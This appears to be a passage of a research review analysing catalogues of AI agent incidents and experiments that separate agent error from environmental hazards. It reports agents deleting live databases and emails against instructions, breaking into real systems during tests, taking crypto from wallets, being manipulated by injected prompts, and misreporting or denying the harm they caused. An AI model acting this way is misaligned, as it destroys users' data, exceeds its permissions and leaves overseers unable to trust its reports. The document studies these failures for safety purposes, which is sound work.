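Wang, Alam and colleagues built their catalogue with ROGUE-AI, a system of specialized AI agents. Some searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and others compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's post-mortem. Of 253 incidents, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources. One was reported under a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a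 Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The team kept an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the incident could be reproduced without training a model. This left 199 incidents: 89 attacks on products demonstrated by researchers, 28 incidents from companies' own evaluations, 10 attack campaigns from threat reports, and 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. The most common harm in the wild was data destruction (32 incidents).

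Two language models from different companies labelled each incident's cause, and a third settled disagreements. One human author checked 30 incidents and agreed with the labels on all of them. The third model then labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the cause in 55.

The finding that most harm involved no attacker therefore looks fairly reliable. Even if all six disagreements reduced the count, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have involved no attacker. The ranking of causes is less reliable, because the labels differed in 17 cases and the two leading causes are only two incidents apart.

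### Translating the labels

The third of the five diagnostic questions is whether a program departed from its specification. In an execution algorithm, a departure points to a coding defect. An agent can depart from its specification even if its code is correct, because the language model makes a poor choice. This can be called a model error. The table matches the four most common labels, which cover 61 of the 72 incidents, with the kinds of failure in the trading cases. These matches are inferred from the labels' definitions.

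| Label | Incidents | What the agent did | Closest kind | Other possible kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount | Model error | Deployment error if a live setting pointed to the wrong place; input error if the user named the wrong target |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a high-impact step that would normally need approval or a limit | Omitted constraint | Accepted risk if the owner chose to do without approvals |
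| Goal overreach | 10 | Left the scope of its task to reach its goal | Model error | Omitted constraint if nobody had made the scope clear |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | Lost constraint, loosely | Model error if the rule was still in front of the model |

Omitted constraints account for 21 of the 72 incidents (29%) if only unchecked authority counts as an omission. The figure rises to 54 (75%) if every wrong target and every case of overreach also counts, on the ground that nobody had ruled the action out. Neither number is a strict bound, but the gap shows how much the count depends on what a reasonable reading of each request would include.

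Deployment errors have no label of their own. The team left out incidents in which the vendor's infrastructure had failed. When a report named several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database is therefore labelled as a wrong target, even if the task was also unclear. Under the same rule, a bad setting that led the agent to that database would not be counted either.

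In one wrong-target incident, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club. One of the incidents the team recreated is a similar deletion, in which the agent relied on an old state file, the record of which cloud resources exist. If someone supplied such a file by mistake, the trigger would be outdated data in live use, much like Knight's test-data accident of 2011.

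An outage at Amazon in December 2025 is similarly ambiguous. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the company's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to press coverage that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite. This was a deployment error if the agent's live permissions differed from the ones Amazon had approved, and an omitted constraint if they matched.

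### Two instructions that did not hold

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. SaaStr's founder had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze", though Wang, Alam and colleagues note that it had also misreported its actions.

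The founder had stated the constraint, and no software update or lost message had removed it. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions. Replit had also let the agent do development work on the same database as the live site. By the diagnostic questions this was a lost constraint, since a specified limit failed to work, but the term fits loosely because nothing had disabled the freeze. "Model error" is more precise, and the error destroyed live data because no hard block prevented it.

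Wang, Alam and colleagues summarize the 62 incidents without an attacker as cases in which an agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard, and they cite Replit's shared database as an example. That summary describes many of the wrong-target cases well, but it leaves out the founder's repeated ban on changes in the Replit case.

A deletion of e-mails in 2026 fits the definition of a lost constraint much better. A director of alignment at Meta was using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, on her Gmail inbox. She had told the agent only to suggest deletions. When a conversation grows too long for the language model, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary. The summary omitted her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages.

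She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 e-mails. This fully qualifies as a runaway incident because only something outside the agent's own logic stopped it. The fault resembles the loss of Knight's share counter, since in both cases a routine operation on the software removed an existing limit without anyone noticing. If the mail account had let the agent read e-mails but not delete them, the summary could not have removed the limit.

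### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token while trying to send a stranger about $300. Its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, that he had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, access to trading systems and an account on the social network X. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

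The trouble began when the agent produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the language model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected every further request in that session. OpenClaw, which ran this agent too, normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it compacts a conversation. It did not do so here because the session had crashed instead of filling up.

Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed its habit of giving money away but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a user asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency amount then worth about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of its own token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

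Press reports value the gift at either $250,000 or about $441,000. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values the tokens at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and says they later rose to more than $420,000. HodlFM gives $441,788 as the value at the time, but its social media post the next day gave $250,000, the same figure the agent gave shortly after the transfer.

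Other evidence suggests that the lower figure is closer to the gift's value at the time of the transfer. The gift was 5% of the supply, so a value of $250,000 would put the whole supply at about $5 million, and $441,788 would put it at $8.8 million. HodlFM reports that the value of the whole supply fell to about $600,000 when the recipient sold, then rebounded to more than $8 million as the story spread, which fits the higher figure.

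The recipient got only about $40,000, rather than either figure, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. Pash puts his loss at roughly $450,000, but the agent had received nearly all the tokens as a gift, and he reports that its wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day.

The published explanations also differ. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a news-based incident monitor, attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. Wang, Alam and colleagues also treat the case as a unit error.

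The misplaced-decimal explanation requires a coincidence, because a slip of exactly three decimal places would have had to match the agent's entire balance by chance. It seems plausible at first because 52,439 tokens were worth about $250. Pash's account explains the match, and he had the transcripts, but he also set up the agent, so outsiders have only his word for the details.

If Pash is right, two faults preceded the transfer. The tool name was too long, a coding defect that a newer version of OpenClaw had reportedly fixed, and the model failed to separate the new tokens from the old ones. Pash had no cap on transfer size, and a limit of, say, $1,000 would have blocked the gift whichever explanation is correct. The $50,000 in the wallet had roughly limited what he could lose, until strangers raised the amount at stake to several times that.

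It is also unclear what the agent was told to do. Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. ForkLog reports that he told it to turn $50,000 into $1 million, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that he told it to "make no mistakes". If the goal was to make $1 million, giving any money to strangers was an odd thing to do, whereas under Pash's version the only error was the amount.

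### Other agents that trade or pay

Ten of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents involve payments or trading. In five, someone manipulated the agent, four times through text it should not have obeyed and once by persuasion. Four more are classed as unchecked authority, and one, presumably Lobstar Wilde, as a wrong target. Ten incidents are too few to compare these agents with other kinds, though outsiders have an obvious motive to manipulate an agent that holds money.

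Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe one such theft from 2025. An attacker got into the dashboard of a trading agent and entered deceptive prompts, and nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, about $106,200, had left the wallet. In 2026 an attacker used a post in Morse code to get the chatbot Grok to relay an instruction that moved funds from another wallet. The diagnostic questions were not designed for attacks, but an input error is the closest match, because the system received an instruction that its owner never gave.

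Customers can also talk an agent into losses without hacking anything. Over three weeks in 2025, a version of Anthropic's Claude ran a vending business in an office to make a profit. Customers persuaded it to set prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. A minimum price that the agent could not change would have stopped it from giving goods away, much as a price floor stops an execution algorithm.

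Besides losing money, an agent can take it from others. Lyon (2026), in *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, reports that an OpenAI research agent took ether from a wallet using recovery phrases (lists of words that restore access to a wallet) that anyone could have obtained. The ether was on a test network, where coins normally have no market value. Taking it was technically easy, so the owner's protection depended on the agent treating the wallet as someone else's.

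Simple software bugs still cause similar-looking losses. In June 2026 a trading bot sent 167 ether, worth nearly $300,000, to a random wallet. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum Trading Bot Error Sends $300k to Wrong Wallet* (2026) attributes the transfer to a software bug. A catalogue that recorded only the mistaken payment could easily put it in the same category as Lobstar Wilde's gift.

Far more people can now make such mistakes. Finder reports that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull began offering AI trading agents to ordinary customers in 2026. Under every platform's terms, the customer bears the risk of a bad decision, and the US scheme that protects customers when a broker fails does not cover unwanted trades.

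Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, which limits the possible loss, and notifies the customer of each trade, though the notification may come too late to prevent it. Coinbase lets customers cap the agent's capital and the size of its trades. These caps apply before a trade, but customers have to choose them, and a customer who sets one too high may repeat Merrill Lynch's mistake on a small scale.

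Hua and colleagues propose that companies that provide agents deposit money to back promises that a program can check, such as never paying more than a set amount or never paying a merchant outside an approved list. If the agent's log shows a breach, the user receives a payout. In tests on three sets of tasks, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation. This rose to 79.8% when the agents had to record users' approvals and other relevant details in a structured form.

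### Two broader collections

Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew 695 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and sorted them into 12 ways that interaction between a person and an agent can break down. They define agents broadly. About two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, where a person took part at every step, and many of these concerned ordinary chatbots.

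The most common breakdown, with 261 incidents, is a "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. This is close to what leaving C*, the set of actions its principals would have endorsed, means for a trading algorithm. The category does not identify the cause, because a missing limit, a bad setting or a model error can each take an agent outside C*.

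Their other categories mostly concern what the user could see, stop or undo. They cite Replit as an example of insufficient control and OpenClaw as a failed intervention. In 60 incidents users saw a failure but had no time to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. These categories help a designer decide where to put an approval step or a stop button, but they do not separate omitted constraints from deployment errors.

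*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It lists 92 safety failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm. Nearly half of those 87 involved physical machines running AI that was not generative. The registry has 81 cases of real harm in which an agent based on generative AI itself acted, and 34 of these were safety failures without an adversary.

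That is 42%, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents. The two catalogues probably differ because of what they include. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately, whereas the registry has a broad class for attacks in the wild. The registry also goes back further. Whether "most" harm from agents involves an attacker therefore depends on whether agents that criminals use as tools are counted.

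Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people perceive these risks.

### What bug trackers record

On a bug tracker, where developers report and fix software faults, the Lobstar Wilde incident would appear as an over-long tool name, possibly with no mention of the lost tokens. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied such records from 40 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They filtered these to 13,602 reports and repairs and examined a sample of 385 by hand.

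Mismatched data formats were the most common cause, with 101 faults (28%), such as when a language model's output lacks the structure that the next program requires. Dependency drift, in which a change to outside software breaks the agent, caused 79 (22%). Problems with the agent's stored state caused 51, and changes in how programs must communicate with language models caused 42. The percentages are out of 361 because the published counts of causes do not add up to the full 385.

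Format mismatches are mostly coding defects. Dependency drift is harder to classify. It is a deployment error if an outside library changed after the developers had approved a particular version, because the live software then differed from the approved one, but it is a defect in their plan if they had agreed to accept whatever version was newest. Ambiguous configuration and wrong credentials, which are closer to ordinary deployment errors, together caused only 20 faults.

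Many of these faults are harmless outside the developer's office because they stop the program from starting. One agent framework, for example, would not install on Windows because it needed a library that does not support Windows. Build and installation errors made up about 17% of the recorded symptoms, while strange behaviour by the agent made up 7%. News reports more often cover software that keeps running and does something harmful.

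Shah and colleagues widened the gap when they cleaned their data. They removed user mistakes, such as incorrect set-up, which would include some deployment errors. They also removed requests for new features. If a user had asked OpenClaw's developers to cap transfers, that would probably have counted as a feature request, so the sample would have excluded an omitted constraint that someone had noticed. The sample also leans towards the frameworks developers use to build agents. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications.

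News-based catalogues have the reverse weakness. A journalist can usually find out that an agent deleted a database, but not which version of a library it was running. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive evidence such as the agent's written reasoning. They want investigators to have activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Without these, a deployment error may look like a foolish decision by the agent.

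### Why the counts are not rates

ROGUE-AI's count of eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. If people used agents for ten times as many tasks in 2026, the rate of incidents per task would have fallen. Nobody has published a matching count of the tasks that agents completed safely, and Wang, Alam and colleagues warn that their catalogue probably over-represents the incidents people write about.

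Wang, Zhu and colleagues also write that their counts describe the documented record, not how common each failure is in use. Kumar and colleagues say their counts should not be used to estimate failure rates, compare vendors or judge how well safeguards work, partly because people seldom report safeguards that worked. In 390 of their 487 records, the sources do not show how any safeguard performed.

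The databases also miss many incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the databases were independent samples of the same pool, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents, compared with the 30 recorded. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on press coverage and so tend to miss the same events. The team's own search also missed entries. A check of 280 that it had not selected found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed roughly 230 in all.

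Harm rates in the Agent Incident Registry can mislead about the danger of autonomy because the mix of sources differs between levels of autonomy. Among the generative systems that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers who had reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, usually before anyone suffered harm. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants.

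## Experiments that separate the agent's conduct from its surroundings

At Knight, seven correctly updated servers handled the same kind of order as the faulty eighth, so investigators could see roughly what would have happened without the deployment error. Reports of AI agent incidents almost never include such a comparison. If an agent deletes a company's database, the model may have been careless or misunderstood the task, or the company may have given it too much access, and each fault needs a different fix. The agent's own account is unreliable. When Wang, Alam and colleagues had agents work through simulated incidents, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

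An experimenter can make the missing comparison by changing one thing and rerunning the agent more than once, because a language model may choose differently each time it gets the same task.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

The ROGUE-AI system rebuilds incidents offline, with invented data, in two versions. The incident version contains the hazard that the report blames, such as a test program connected to a live database. The matched control keeps the task but lacks the hazard. The hazard's effect on a given model is

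τ = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of finding it in the world. This matters because companies that let agents work on live databases may also give them vaguer instructions. A comparison between companies would mix the two effects.

The difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of τ if the harm is possible in the incident version, the harm is impossible in the control, and the two versions differ only in the hazard. The team tested the first two conditions with deliberately reckless scripts and the third by comparing files, tools and prompts. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked the files or accounts for harm.

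The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents did harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and at most 1% of control runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 64 of 357 incident runs and 1 of 549 control runs, so its average τ is about 0.18. In seven of the replications that produced harm, no control passed the check on differences, so part of the gap in those seven may have another cause.

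Wang, Alam and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a single harmful run was enough to count and because the figure includes 39 replications in which the five models did no harm at first. Those 39 succeeded only with older or weaker models or after changes to the set-up. In the main runs, 32 of the 108 replications showed a statistically clear effect, but each had about 15 incident runs, so a modest effect could easily have been missed.

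Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. The agent's conduct may still have mattered a good deal, because a bad habit shared by all five models would add nothing to the differences between them. Including a sixth model that always asked before deleting anything would have raised the models' share of the variation.

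Other runs left the hazard in place and changed what the agent knew about it. Without a note, agents did harm in 85% to 98% of runs on the replications that each model had repeated most reliably. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, the rate fell to 1 run in 40 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, it was 83% to 98%. Much of the harm therefore depended on both the hazard and the agent's ignorance of it.

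### The shared database at Replit

In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function during a freeze on changes. According to a text file in the project, the tests use the same database as the live site. Running the tests rebuilds a table in that database and deletes 1,206 records. Programmers normally run the tests after a repair, so the agent can destroy the data without doing anything that looks dangerous. In the control, the tests build their table in a temporary database.

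The records disappeared in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs, which puts τ at about 0.5. In these runs, however, the danger of a shared database varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in six runs, or in 60 more that the team added later. GPT-5.6-sol, another OpenAI model, did no harm in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in one of three. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

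Both versions included the freeze, so comparing them does not measure the freeze's effect. The case for calling the original incident a model error depends on that freeze. The experiment does support the claim that this kind of deletion required the shared database.

### What a replication leaves open

A replication can show that a cause could produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original event. Wang, Alam and colleagues, for example, rebuilt the Lobstar Wilde transfer as a confusion of units, whereas the agent's creator blamed the agent's lost memory of tokens it already owned. GPT-5.6-luna never confused the units in 60 extra runs, though Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, did. Even if every model had done so, the result would show only that a confusion of units can empty a wallet, and the creator's explanation could still be true.

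Reports also seldom give the model's version, its standing instructions or the conversation before the harmful step, so whoever builds a replication has to fill in these details. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first replications, the old and new ones agreed in only 6 cases on whether the harm recurred.

For the same reason, a failed replication does not refute a report. The team could not reproduce the cloud version of the deletion by Amazon's Kiro agent, but the published accounts describe the harmful command and very little of what led up to it.

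### Lost limits and available actions

The OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta director's e-mails had lost an instruction when its software summarised a long conversation. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how much damage such a loss can do. They gave agents simulated office and engineering tasks and varied two conditions independently: whether the agent's limits stayed in its working memory or were lost when a summary replaced the history, and whether a forbidden action that would work was available. The agents always had a permitted way to do the task.

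The table shows how often an agent took a forbidden action that had a real effect in the simulation. Each cell covers 300 runs, spread over five models and six kinds of task.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept in memory | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The design guaranteed both zeros, because an agent cannot take an action that is unavailable. The evidence is in the right-hand column, where violations rose from 28 to 165 when the limits were missing. The team also varied the urgency of the task, which mattered less. With the limits missing and a forbidden action available, urgency raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%.

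In ten further kinds of urgent task, agents without their limits committed violations in 62% of 250 runs. When the team restored the limits and changed nothing else, the agents committed no violations in another 250 runs. A summary that kept the limits also led to no violations in 100 runs, so summarising was not harmful in itself. A summary that dropped them led to violations in 87 of 100 runs, but that figure comes from the four tasks with the highest rates. In one of these, the agent was supposed to prepare the reversal of a software update and wait for a manager's approval. When the summary omitted the approval rule, the agent reversed the update without approval in all 25 runs.

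The software that writes the summary is part of the agent's surroundings, as are the conditions in the table's columns, so the rows do not show the agent's conduct alone. An agent that no longer has an instruction is not disobeying it, and by the five diagnostic questions, most of the 165 violations are lost constraints. The 28 violations in which the agent broke a limit it could still read are clearer failures of conduct.

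It is still uncertain how often a lost instruction leads to deleted e-mails. Ying and colleagues made a forbidden action available in 20 mailbox runs with GPT-5.6-luna, and the model broke its limits in 5 of them. In ROGUE-AI's replication of the OpenClaw incident, the same model did no harm in 30 repeated runs. The results evidently depend heavily on the details of the simulated mailbox.

### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

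Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, combines the two factors in one equation. Suppose an agent makes a series of attempts at a task. Let a be the chance that a given attempt goes outside the permitted scope, and b the chance that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. The chance of an out-of-scope effect is then

e = ab

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, then e is 0.1, and halving either a or b lowers e to 0.05. If b is zero, the agent's attempts have no effect, however many it makes, as in the left-hand column of the table.

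The risk accumulates over a run. If nothing else can end the run, an out-of-scope effect occurs within ten attempts in 65% of runs when e is 0.1, and in 40% when e is 0.05. The full model also allows the agent to finish the task or stop safely. If e is 0.1 and the agent also has a 0.1 chance of stopping at each attempt, the risk falls from 65% to 45%, so a reliable way to stop safely reduces the risk almost as much as halving a or b.

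Few experiments measure how often agents attempt prohibited actions (a) separately from how often those attempts succeed (b). Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whom Bouke cites, found that agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation, agents made such attempts in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. b was about 0.5 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, counting runs instead of individual attempts. Someone who saw only the success rates, 41% and 12%, would probably conclude that the second group of agents behaved better, although they attempted prohibited actions in more of their runs. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined, 79 did not distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones.

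Bouke warns against treating a, the agent's willingness to try, as a fixed property of the agent and b, its chance of success, as a fixed property of the environment. The agent's willingness to try depends on the tools available to it and on what happened to its earlier attempts, and its chance of success depends on which attempt it chooses.

Bouke also audited 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 19 of them, the agent had open network access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. This is poor evidence that weak environments matter more than badly behaved agents, because developers write most such reports after an attempt has succeeded. If a closed network stops an agent, there is usually no incident to report. The reports also omit how many attempts failed, so nobody can estimate a or b from them. Only one of the incidents, the deletion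 of a live database in July 2025, happened in deployment. The others occurred in tests or training, so the sample is far from ordinary use.

In thirteen of the incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. At least six involved a task the agent could not complete within its permitted scope, though the two readers who judged feasibility agreed in only 55% of cases.

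### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Four of the 22 incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models. The models had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

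Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The company based this diagnosis on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. It revised the diagnosis six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after restarting the models at chosen points with altered evidence and checking whether they still went ahead.

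Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When restarted with nothing changed, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model, a sentence stating the scope could have supplied the omitted constraint.

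Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive to evidence. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. Adding signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but only an unambiguous statement deterred it. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

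The tests also lacked a reliable way for the agent to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after accidentally making its task impossible, but a second misconfiguration had broken the abort command. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. In Bouke's terms, the faulty command reduced the chance of a safe stop to zero. When the researchers gave another model permission to end the task if the environment had failed, it did so in every rerun that started from the loss of its target.

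By the five diagnostic questions, these four incidents began with a deployment error, because the live network settings differed from the intended ones. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them all. But the models also contributed. In the same simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so the difference came from the models.

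These rates are rough because the restarted runs inherited whatever the model had already done wrong, and language models graded most of the results. The newer models also did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. Still, the revision went against Anthropic's own interest by moving part of the blame from a configuration mistake to the models it sells.

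### Dividing the blame between two factors

When two factors multiply, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed. As an invented example, suppose a is 0.05 for a careful agent and 0.2 for a careless one, while b is 0.1 in a tightly controlled environment and 0.5 in a loose one. The table gives e, the chance of an out-of-scope effect on each attempt.

| | Tight environment (b = 0.1) | Loose environment (b = 0.5) |
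|---|---|---|
| Careful agent (a = 0.05) | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Careless agent (a = 0.2) | 2% | 10% |

Moving from the safest cell to the most dangerous one adds 9.5 percentage points. The agent's carelessness accounts for 1.5 of those points (16%) if the agent changes first, and 7.5 (79%) if the environment changes first. The loose environment accounts for the remaining 8 or 2 points. There is no arithmetical reason to prefer either order.

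Wang, Alam and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in individual runs. They restarted 208 harmful runs at the first harmful step and changed one element at a time, for example by adding a warning or removing time pressure. In 62 runs, two or more changes each cut the harm by at least half. It would be a mistake to look for one real cause in those runs, and Leveson's objection to single causes is strongest for them. The five diagnostic questions give each incident a single label, which does not measure how much each fault contributed.

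The effort each repair requires is easier to compare. In the Replit replication, giving the tests a temporary database stopped the deletions with every model. Anthropic knew how to fix the test environments by isolating them from the internet as intended, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning when it searched its training data.

Some controls on the environment also hinder useful work. When a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, none of the five models did harm, but GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, though the two sets of tasks differed.

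Which repair is easier also depends on who makes it. A company that uses an agent can separate its own databases in an afternoon but cannot retrain the model. The model's developer cannot inspect every customer's settings, and a careless agent behaves the same way for all of them. The developer may therefore do better to reduce a, even if each customer would find it easier to reduce b.
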